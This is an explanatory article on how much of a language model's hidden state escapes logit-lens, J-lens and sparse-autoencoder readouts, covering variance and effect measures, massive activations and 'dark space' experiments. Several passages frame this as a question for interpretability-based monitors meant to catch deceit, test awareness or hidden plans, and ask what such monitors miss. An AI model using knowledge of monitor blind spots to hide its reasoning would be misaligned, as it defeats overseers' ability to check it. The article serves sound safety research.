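# How much of a language model's hidden state escapes vocabulary and dictionary readouts

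## What is a hidden state, and what do we use to read it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, it scores every token in the vocabulary by how well that token would continue the passage. It computes these scores using long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person at first sight. Interpretability researchers try to translate these numbers, partly out of scientific interest and partly for safety. For example, a developer might want to know whether the numbers encode that the model is being tested, or encode a plan that doesn't appear in its output, because the text a model writes is not always a reliable guide. Researchers now have several methods that turn the numbers into words or named concepts, but all of them leave out some of the information.

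### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that keep one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token position and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

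For a model with L layers, the last hidden state at a position is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token at that position. a_1 is the update from the first layer's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and m_1 is the update from its feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. Stopping the sum after layer 10 gives the hidden state at layer 10. Although the terms are simply added, each update is a nonlinear function of what is already in the stream.

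*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. So if a model computes something in layer 10 and uses it in layer 30, the result must be present in some form in the hidden states between them. A complete reading of those hidden states would include that result, but an incomplete reading might miss it.

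The model rescales the last hidden state (a step called normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the rescaled state, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Since the last state is a sum, each score is a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum of one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward network, so a researcher can calculate how much a given layer directly added to the score of "Paris".

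A layer can also affect the output indirectly, by adding something that doesn't change the scores itself but that a later layer uses. There seems to be plenty of room for this, because Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions. That leaves the others free for layers to store information in.

### Two families of readout

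A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into something a person can interpret. Vocabulary readouts score the state against tokens and produce a ranked list. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to a state from a middle layer, as if it came from the last layer. This assumes that both layers use the same coordinates, which is reasonable for late layers but poor for early ones. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, maps the hidden state to the final layer using the state's average linear effect on present and future outputs, then applies the unembedding.

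*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, gives an example of such a readout. The experimenters told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens token across a range of layers was "orange", which appears nowhere in the sentence. The J-lens also assigns each token a direction in the stream, called a J-lens vector. One can try to rebuild the hidden state by adding a few of these vectors with positive weights. The J-space is the set of vectors that such sums can produce, usually with a limit of 25 tokens.

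Dictionary readouts start from the rebuilding. They write the hidden state as

h = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n + b + e

which is, up to notation, the equation that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, begin with. Each d_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, that ideally stands for one concept. The number f_i gives the strength of that feature in this particular state, and nearly all the f_i are zero. The offset b is the same for every state. Whatever the features and the offset fail to reproduce goes into the error, e. Marks and colleagues do not throw the error away. In their diagrams of how the small model Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, error terms are nodes in their own right, next to the features.

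A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions. It is a network that researchers train to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features and a target average of 10 to 150 active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it or the tokens it promotes. Unlike the basic form of the J-lens, which covers only concepts with a one-token name, SAEs can also learn features that don't correspond to any single token.

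Superposition is the usual explanation for why a state with a few thousand entries needs a dictionary of a million directions. Networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in a tiny network fitting five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

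This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring arms of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 makes each neighbour look active at 0.31. A network can filter out this faint signal as long as few features are active together. Spaces with many dimensions also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, even though only n directions can be at exact right angles to each other.

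It is less certain how well this describes real language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. If red is at (1, 0) and blue is at (0, 1), purple can be a third colour at (1, 1) in the same two dimensions. But (1, 1) could also mean that red and blue are both present, and the vector alone doesn't show which. Some features may also not be single directions. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) point to earlier findings of circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models, which take up more than one dimension and so fit awkwardly into a dictionary of single directions.

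### Probes and interventions

A probe is narrower than a lens or a dictionary. Researchers collect hidden states with known labels, such as those from true and false statements, and train a simple classifier, usually linear, to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the state carries the property in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), summarizes this limitation as "decodability is not causality".

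Researchers test what a model uses by changing its computation during a run and comparing the outputs with and without the change. In ablation, they remove a component of a hidden state by setting it to zero or to its average value, then let the model continue.

Swapping replaces the component with a different value. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When the experimenters replaced the soccer component of the hidden states with an equal amount of the rugby component and left everything else alone, it answered "Rugby". Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, use a cruder swap that replaces part of the hidden state with part of one from a different text. They then rescale the result to the original length, so that the model is not simply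 reacting to an unusually long or short vector.

Clamping means holding a component at the value it had in an undisturbed run while changing something else. If an edit outside the J-space changes the model's answer, the edited part may drive the answer by itself, or later layers may translate the edit back into the J-space and change the answer from there. If the effect remains when the J-lens coordinates are clamped, it did not pass through those coordinates.

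All of these interventions can mislead in the same way. An edited state may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so if the output degrades badly, the cause could be general damage rather than the loss of that component. Kuleshova and colleagues control for this by making a second edit elsewhere in the state, chosen to harm ordinary text prediction equally, and comparing the two edits' effects.

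### Three remainders

Every readout leaves a remainder, and the literature has a habit of giving different remainders similar names.

The dark part of a hidden state is the part that has little effect on the unembedding's output. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the stream by how much the unembedding matrix stretches them. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the 5% stretched least "dark", and shows that some components of the model Llama 2 are equipped to write mostly in those directions. In the two 8-billion-parameter models on which Kuleshova and colleagues ran their interventions, this dark space has 205 of about 4,100 dimensions. The least-stretched directions can still matter, even for the very next word. After "She poured the milk into the", the choice between "cup" and "glass" can depend on a tiny difference between two scores. Xu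 (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found that edits to the last hidden state along these directions move the scores less than random edits of the same length, but on average change the prediction several times as much.

The lens remainder is the part of a hidden state that a lens does not account for. For the J-lens, it is the hidden state minus its J-space component, which is the nearest vector in the J-space. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may well span the whole stream. If they do, a sum of them could rebuild any state exactly, provided it could use any number of tokens and negative weights. This remainder therefore depends on restrictions that the experimenters chose, especially the limit on the number of tokens.

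The SAE error is the e in the dictionary equation. Engels and colleagues call it "dark matter". This name is confusing because the error is different from the dark space, and Kuleshova and colleagues later named a measure of the dark space the "Dark Matter Ratio".

In a made-up model without normalization, the residual stream has three entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, "tea" and "coffee". At some middle layer, the hidden state is h = (3, 2, 1). The unembedding's row for "tea" is (1, 0, 0) and its row for "coffee" is (0, 1, 0). The third entry of h doesn't affect either token's score, so the dark part of h is (0, 0, 1).

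Now suppose the later layers always erase the second entry and copy the third into its place. (Real models may do similar things. Elhage and colleagues (2021) report hints of neurons and attention heads that clear out parts of the stream.) The J-lens accounts for this, so its vector for "tea" is (1, 0, 0) and its vector for "coffee" is (0, 0, 1). Together they rebuild (3, 0, 1) and leave a remainder of (0, 2, 0).

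Finally, the SAE in this example has four features, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, −0.8), and no offset. There are more features than dimensions, but every feature has 0 as its first entry. The SAE rebuilds (0, 2, 1) from the first two features and leaves an error of (3, 0, 0).

| Readout | Part of h = (3, 2, 1) it accounts for | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1), the dark part |
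| J-lens | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0), the lens remainder |
| SAE | (0, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 0), the SAE error |

Each entry of h escapes exactly one of the three readouts. This could matter because a readout can miss an entry that affects the model's output. If we ablate the third entry by setting it to zero, the logit lens at this layer still gives 3 for "tea" and 2 for "coffee". But the model's final score for "coffee" falls from 1 to 0, because the later layers have nothing left to copy.

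In a real model, the remainders can overlap, and the dark directions affect the readout weakly, while the toy model's dark direction doesn't affect it at all. Still, we can't determine the size of one remainder from the size of another, and a second readout helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed.

Suppose a developer uses these tools to build a monitor that raises an alarm when a J-lens token or an SAE feature suggests deceit. The monitor can respond only to the part of the hidden state that its readouts capture. How large is the rest, and does the model use it to compute anything the developer would want to know about?

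## What does it mean to say that part of a hidden state is unexplained?

The unexplained part of a hidden state can be large in three senses. It can account for much of the variation between hidden states, contain much of the information that a person could recover from them, or have a large effect on what the model does. Papers report all three as percentages, often using the word "explained" for each, but the unexplained part can be small in one sense and large in another.

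### A hidden state with two coordinates

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its hidden state at some layer is h = (x, y). The value of x is √99 for half of the questions and −√99 for the other half. The value of y is 1 for half of the questions and −1 for the other half, independently of x. Each coordinate averages zero, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 99 for x and 1 for y.

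The later layers don't use x. The model gives "yes" a probability of 98% when y is 1 and "no" a probability of 98% when y is −1. If someone set y to 0, each answer would get 50%.

A readout that recovers only x, but recovers it perfectly, rebuilds the state as ĥ = (x, 0) and leaves the remainder r = h − ĥ = (0, y). It explains 99% of the variance but none of the behaviour, because the behaviour depends only on y, which accounts for the other 1%.

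### Measures of size

The simplest measure is the norm share, the length of the remainder divided by the length of the state:

norm share = ‖r‖ / ‖h‖

Every state in the example has length 10 and the remainder has length 1, so the norm share is 10%. Some papers use squared lengths, which would make the share 1%. Both measures include whatever is the same in every state. If we add a third coordinate that is always 30, the squared length rises from 100 to 1,000. A readout that returned (0, 0, 30) for every question would account for 90% of that squared length without distinguishing between any of the questions.

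The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) avoids this problem by subtracting the mean state, h̄:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E stands for the average over tokens, and the variance explained is 1 − FVU. The readout that always returns (0, 0, 30) now explains none of the variance. FVU can exceed 1 if the reconstructions are further from the true states than the average state is. FVU is a good measure of how closely a readout reconstructs the states, but it weights each direction by how much the states vary along it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

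*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a second formula with nearly the same name. It takes the variance of the error instead of the average squared error, so an error that is the same for every token adds nothing to the total. For a readout that always returned (x + 5, y), the first formula would give 25% of the variance as unexplained and the second would give 0%.

Any set of directions explains some variance by luck, so a careful comparison subtracts what random directions would achieve:

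excess = variance explained by k chosen directions − variance explained by k random directions

In two dimensions, one random direction explains 50% of the variance on average, so the readout of x is 49 points above chance. In thousands of dimensions, one random direction usually explains a small fraction of a percent, so even a low percentage can be well above chance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), for example, a learned direction explained only 4.8% of the variance at one layer of the model Qwen2.5-3B, but none of 500 random directions explained as much.

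The control should also draw on as many candidate vectors as the readout. If a J-lens decomposition can use any 25 vectors from a whole vocabulary, the control should use 25 from an equally long list of random vectors. This matters especially because there is a proof that J-lens directions may explain any amount of variance.

### Measures of effect

To find out whether the model can do without the remainder, researchers replace h with ĥ and let the model run on. They then measure the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The unit is the nat. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual summary, the fraction of loss recovered:

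loss recovered = (L_zero − L_readout) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_readout is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the hidden state set to zero. In the example, the model can only guess when given the readout of x, as it would with a state of zeros, so the readout recovers 0%.

This measure's weakness is its baseline, because zeroing a hidden state damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, but the remaining 1.8% raised the loss to what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

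The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no such baseline. It compares the output probabilities before the replacement, p, with those after it, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The KL divergence is zero when the outputs are identical. For the readout of x, it is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.5), or about 0.60 nats. Unlike the loss, KL also reflects changes among tokens that didn't come next.

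Both measures are usually averages over ordinary text, and the damage can be very uneven. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, compressed the final hidden states of the small model GPT-2 to fewer and fewer coordinates. Eight coordinates were enough to preserve the prediction for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128, and rare words needed the most. So the average can be low even when the effect on an unusual kind of text is large.

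The most direct measure of effect is to alter the remainder and count how often the behaviour changes:

change rate = share of inputs for which the answer from ĥ + r′ differs from the answer from ĥ + r

Here r′ is what replaces the remainder r in an ablation or a swap. In the example, reversing the sign of the remainder (0, y) reverses every answer. A high rate is strong evidence that the model uses the remainder if equally large random edits have much less effect. A low rate doesn't guarantee that the remainder is unused, because the experimenters tested only some inputs, behaviours and edits.

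### A measure of information

A researcher can also train a probe on the remainder alone and report its accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly. A probe trained on (0, y) would predict the model's answer every time, while one trained on (x, 0) would do no better than chance.

A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorizing which words belong to which class, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which assign each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels equally well, its accuracy on the real ones is not evidence that the hidden state encodes the concept.

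Probes can also be too powerful to be informative. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full hidden state of the model Chameleon-7B told different tasks apart with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, so the result didn't show where the relevant computation happened. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss a property that the state encodes nonlinearly.

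| Measure | Readout of x | Readout of y |
|---|---|---|
| Norm share of the remainder | 10% | 99.5% |
| FVU | 1% | 99% |
| Variance explained, minus a random direction | +49 points | −49 points |
| Loss recovered | 0% | 100% |
| KL divergence after replacement | 0.60 nats | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe for the answer, trained on the remainder | 100% | 50% |
| Answers that change when the remainder changes sign | 100% | 0% |

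### How a few large numbers distort variance figures

Real hidden states can be just as lopsided. A few coordinates take values thousands of times the median. These coordinates are the same for almost any text, but the large values appear at only a few token positions, most often the first. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes these massive activations as nearly constant and independent of the input, yet essential, because a model's performance collapses after zeroing even the largest few. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early feed-forward networks, which strongly amplify any token that lines up with a certain trigger direction. Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that many attention heads attend heavily to.

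Subtracting the mean doesn't remove very large values. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 100 tokens and 0 at the others, its mean is 10, so its value at the first token is still 990 after the subtraction. That token accounts for 99% of the coordinate's variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

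FVU = w × FVU_along + (1 − w) × FVU_outside

For the readout of x in the example, this is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 99.89%. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the variance outside it. The variance outside that direction is only 0.11% of the total, so the overall FVU was 0.04%, and by the standard measure 99.96% of the variance would be explained.

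The figure depends heavily on which tokens are included. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B it fell only from 77% to 67%, then to 15% once they also left out other special tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B it hardly changed, at 99.7%. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, leaves out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, but judging by the Qwen figures, this would not be enough.

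The length of the texts also affects the FVU, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for the small model Pythia-160M on passages of 128 tokens and found an FVU of 2.4%. On texts joined into passages of 2,049 tokens, the same SAE had an FVU of 11.9%. Outside the dominant direction, its error was about the same, at 19% and 18%.

Massive activations can also make a readout look worse than it is. Qwen-Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained on data that excluded extreme activations. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one of these SAEs had an FVU of 102% on all tokens, but 24% once Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations. At layer 18, however, the same exclusion raised the FVU of a similar SAE from 23% to 33%.

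The dominant direction is sometimes like x, large and useless. At GPT-2's final layer, Quemy found that two directions hold 90% of the variance, and that flattening the variation along them while keeping the mean did not hurt the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which together hold 99% of it, raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 29 to 269. Quemy also pushed the state by equal distances along different directions. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions that Quemy had chosen for their effect on the output. In Pythia-70M, however, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most for the output.

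In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction is large in two of the three senses. It has nearly all the variance, and replacing the state's value along it with the overall average raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats, while removing a random direction barely changed the loss. But it contains little of the information that Delisle and Tan looked for. A linear prediction of the model's uncertainty about the next token accounted for 4% of the variation using that direction alone and 68% using the rest of the state.

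Results from GPT-2 and Llama suggest why. In both models, replacing the value with its average at the same token position, instead of its overall average, left the loss almost unchanged. The models seem to need a large value at the first token, but that value contains almost no information about the particular text.

### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

If readouts favour high-variance directions, they may miss concepts that lie in other directions. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, examined where concepts lie in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, SmolLM2, OLMoE and JetMoE families. For each of 27 concepts that pairs of words can express, such as verb forms, they computed a concept vector from the average difference between the final-layer states for the two words in each pair.

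The variance in this study is that of the unembedding matrix, not the hidden states. The researchers ranked the directions of the stream by how strongly the matrix's rows extend along them, which is closely related to the ranking that defines the dark space. They then compared how fast a concept vector's squared length and the unembedding's variance accumulate down the ranking. If both accumulate at the same rate, a plot of one against the other is a diagonal line. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the real curve and that diagonal, and it is negative when the concept vector lies mostly along low-variance directions.

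The mean Gini deviation was −0.282, and all 17 models had negative values (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁹). On average, half of a concept vector's squared length lay outside the directions that account for 92.6% of the unembedding's variance.

The p-value makes the result look stronger than it is, because random vectors also fall below the diagonal, with Gini deviations from −0.16 to −0.28. They do so because a random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, while most of the unembedding's variance is in the first few. Concepts lay further into the tail than matched random vectors in 13 of the 17 models, with an average gap of −0.082. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

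Acharya and colleagues also got negative values from SAE features (−0.19 to −0.28) and from probes (−0.17 and −0.19), so the averaging method did not create the effect by cancelling whatever the paired words share. But these values fall within the range for random vectors, so they add little evidence that concepts are concentrated in the tail. The study also tested only word-level concepts, so we don't know whether honesty or planning would behave the same way.

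*From Stories to Features* (2026) measured the variance of the hidden states themselves and found that, across 32 stories, they varied more from token to token along concept vectors than along random directions. This is compatible with the result of Acharya and colleagues, because the hidden states also vary considerably along the unembedding's weakest directions. Xu found that shortly before the final layer, these directions hold 1.5 to 6.6 times as much variance as their number would suggest. The result of Acharya and colleagues therefore bears mainly on the logit lens, which is barely sensitive to those directions. It doesn't show that concepts lie in the few percent of variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct, though they could, since hidden states can vary more along a concept vector than along a random direction even if that vector holds only a small share of the total variance.

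### Decodable and used

When a probe finds a concept in the remainder, a standard way to test whether the model uses it there is to remove the directions the probe relies on and see whether the model performs worse. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* attributes this test to Elazar and colleagues. Experiments with this test showed that how well a probe can read a property need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it.

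Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and used a probe that reads truth from the model's hidden states. They ranked SAE features by how closely they align with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features' larger effect is expected, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. This means the probe mostly reads features other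 than the ones that most influence the answer, though the probe-only features still changed well over the 1% of answers that random features did.

The shared features were also small by the other measures. Removing them reduced the state's length by 5.7% on average and changed the output distribution by only 0.11 nats of KL divergence. In a sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so it made the model favor "False" regardless of the facts rather than making it more honest.

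### Why the percentages don't add up

The shares of variance that two readouts explain add only when the parts they explain don't overlap or correlate. If one readout explains 60% of a hidden state and another explains 30%, that doesn't mean that 10% is left, even when both figures come from FVUs measured on the same tokens. In the two-coordinate example, a readout of x explains 99% of the variance, and a readout of the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, explains 50%. These shares sum to 149%, but the two readouts together explain 100%, because they determine the state completely.

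Shares of information overlap in a different way, because a state can hold the same fact twice. If the model copied y into a third coordinate, a probe could read the answer perfectly from either copy. So finding a fact in the remainder doesn't prove that the readout missed it.

The effects of removing different parts of a hidden state don't add either, because later layers are nonlinear. Delisle and Tan split the contribution of the 50 most important SAE features in Qwen-2.5-7B into the part along the dominant direction and the rest. Removing the first part raised the loss by 4.4 nats, and removing the second raised it by 2.0. Removing both raised it by 5.7, which is less than the 6.4 the separate effects sum to.

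Comparing figures across papers is even riskier, because the denominators differ. A norm share is measured against the state's full length, an FVU against its variation around the mean, and a loss-recovered score against the increase in loss when the state is set to zero. Some SAEs also rescale each hidden state before reconstructing it. For one such SAE on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the rescaled ones. So if an SAE misses 5% of the variance and a J-lens decomposition misses 90%, it doesn't follow that the SAE reveals more of the model's computation. Experiments on SAEs confirm that how accurately a state is reconstructed can differ from how well the model's behaviour is preserved.

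## How much lies in directions the output vocabulary barely registers?

In the last layer of recent models, the 5% of directions that least affect the vocabulary scores hold between a quarter and two thirds of the hidden state's squared length. Models also use what they store there, although the evidence is clearest in one model and much weaker in a second.

### Splitting the hidden state

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W is

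W = σ_1 a_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_d a_d v_dᵀ

The v_i are directions in the residual stream, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Each a_i is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, with the same two properties. The singular values σ_i run from largest to smallest. If c_i is the inner product of h with v_i, then h = c_1 v_1 + … + c_d v_d. Leaving normalization aside, its scores are

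Wh = σ_1 c_1 a_1 + σ_2 c_2 a_2 + … + σ_d c_d a_d

A step of length 1 along v_i therefore moves the whole list of scores by a distance of σ_i. If σ_i were zero, the step would change no score, and v_i would lie in the matrix's null space.

The dark space consists of the last few directions. If V_dark is the table with those directions as its columns, the split is

h_dark = V_dark V_darkᵀ h

h_visible = h − h_dark

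The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h.

The singular values in the dark space are small but rarely close to zero, so it is only a near-null space. Xu found that the mean squared singular value of the weakest 5% of directions is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions. A typical step in the dark space therefore moves the scores a bit more than half as far as a step of the same size in a random direction, since distance scales with the square root of that ratio. The exceptions are two directions in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B, which have almost no effect on the scores.

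The 5% cutoff is also a choice, taken from Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, which divides the directions into 20 equal bands and calls the last one dark. The singular values have no gap at that point. In all ten models Xu examined, the largest singular value inside the band was within 0.3% of the next one outside it. Other researchers count as few as ten directions as dark. Papers also differ in whether they fold the final normalization's learned weights into the matrix before decomposing it, so one paper's "dark space" may not be quite the same as another's.

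### How much is there

A vector with no preferred direction spreads its squared length evenly across all dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a dark space of 205 directions would hold 205/4,096, or 5%, of that squared length. The vector's norm share in the dark space would be the square root of that, about 22%, so a reported norm share of 22% would not be unusual.

Kuleshova and colleagues define the Dark Matter Ratio as ‖h_dark‖ / ‖h‖, the length of the dark part divided by the length of the whole hidden state. Xu also measured the dark part's share in the last layer, as they did, but used squared lengths. The table converts each figure into the other form. The conversions are approximate because both papers average over texts.

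| Last hidden state | Share of length | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| No preferred direction | 22% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Kuleshova and colleagues) | 58% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B (Kuleshova and colleagues) | 77% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Xu) | 49% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base version (Xu) | 69% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, base version (Xu) | 83% | 69% |

All of these are far above the baseline. The dark part contributes much less to the scores, accounting for 25% of their total length in Llama and 11% in Qwen3-8B. The non-dark part, though smaller, therefore dominates a logit lens reading of Qwen's last state.

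A large vector that is the same in every state could account for much of these shares. But the dark part also varies from text to text. Xu reports that the dark space has 1.5 to 6.6 times as much variance as its number of directions would suggest, which comes to between 8% and 33% of the total.

There are fewer measurements for earlier layers. In Llama 2 13B, Cancedda used a different ratio from Kuleshova's, dividing the length of the dark part by the length of the visible part. For the average token, this ratio stayed below 0.75 at every layer examined, which corresponds to a norm share of at most 60%. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined the single direction that best summarizes the hidden states of each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. This direction lay mainly in the visible space in the first three layers and was more concentrated in the dark space in the last three.

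### The first token

Cancedda's experiments on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters suggested a different use for the dark space than the one first hypothesized. The initial idea was that a model could keep long-range information there, where it wouldn't interfere with the next word.

An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Heads send the excess to an attention sink, usually the first token. What a head brings back from the sink should disturb the prediction as little as possible, so the sink's content should lie mostly in directions that barely affect the vocabulary scores. In Llama 2 13B, Cancedda found that the feed-forward network in layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely in these "dark" directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it and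 replace it with an ordinary prediction.

Removing the dark part of the hidden states in the early layers badly damaged the model. To test whether the damage came from the sink, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of different texts at the same token position. The first token is identical in every text, so the swap changed every position except the sink. The last 5% of directions then had no special effect on the loss, but they did when Cancedda filtered the first token alone. As long as the dark part stayed in place, removing the quarter of all directions just above the dark band at one layer raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats.

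Cancedda concluded that the dark space mainly serves attention sinks. But the evidence is average loss on 405 short passages, which could hide damage to a particular ability.

### Copying from the context

Kuleshova and colleagues found such an ability. They left the first token untouched in all their experiments, so none of the effects below come from disrupting the attention sink.

The researchers used 128 sequences, each consisting of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. They then swapped the dark parts of different sequences at four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the second half fell almost to zero when the swaps began anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. It fell less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

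As a control, they edited directions from the middle of the singular value ranking. For each group of layers, they added directions until this edit raised the loss on Wikipedia text as much as the original edit had, to within 0.01 nats. This usually took many more than 205 directions. For the main experiment below, it took 2,648 in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama.

That experiment used questions with a doctored passage. In one NQ-Swap example, the question is who played Crocodile Dundee, and the passage names Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan. A model that relies on the passage should assign the false name a higher probability than the true one. The researchers shuffled the dark parts among the positions of each text at layers 20 to 23. For comparison, they asked yes-or-no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, which the model has to answer from memory. The table gives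 the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer or, for the memory questions, to the true one.

| | Undisturbed | Control shuffled | Dark part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, three memory tests | 0.95–1.00 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
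| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three memory tests | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

The Qwen result is hard to explain as general damage, because shuffling the dark part harms the model's use of the passage but leaves memory intact, while the control does more harm to memory. The control's effect also shows that the memory questions are still vulnerable, even though they are short and give shuffling positions less to disrupt.

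Shuffling the dark part made the true answer more likely, but it also made an unrelated name, which appeared in neither the passage nor the model's memory, more likely by almost the same amount. The model seems to have lost access to the passage and favored plausible answers in general, not just the one it had memorized.

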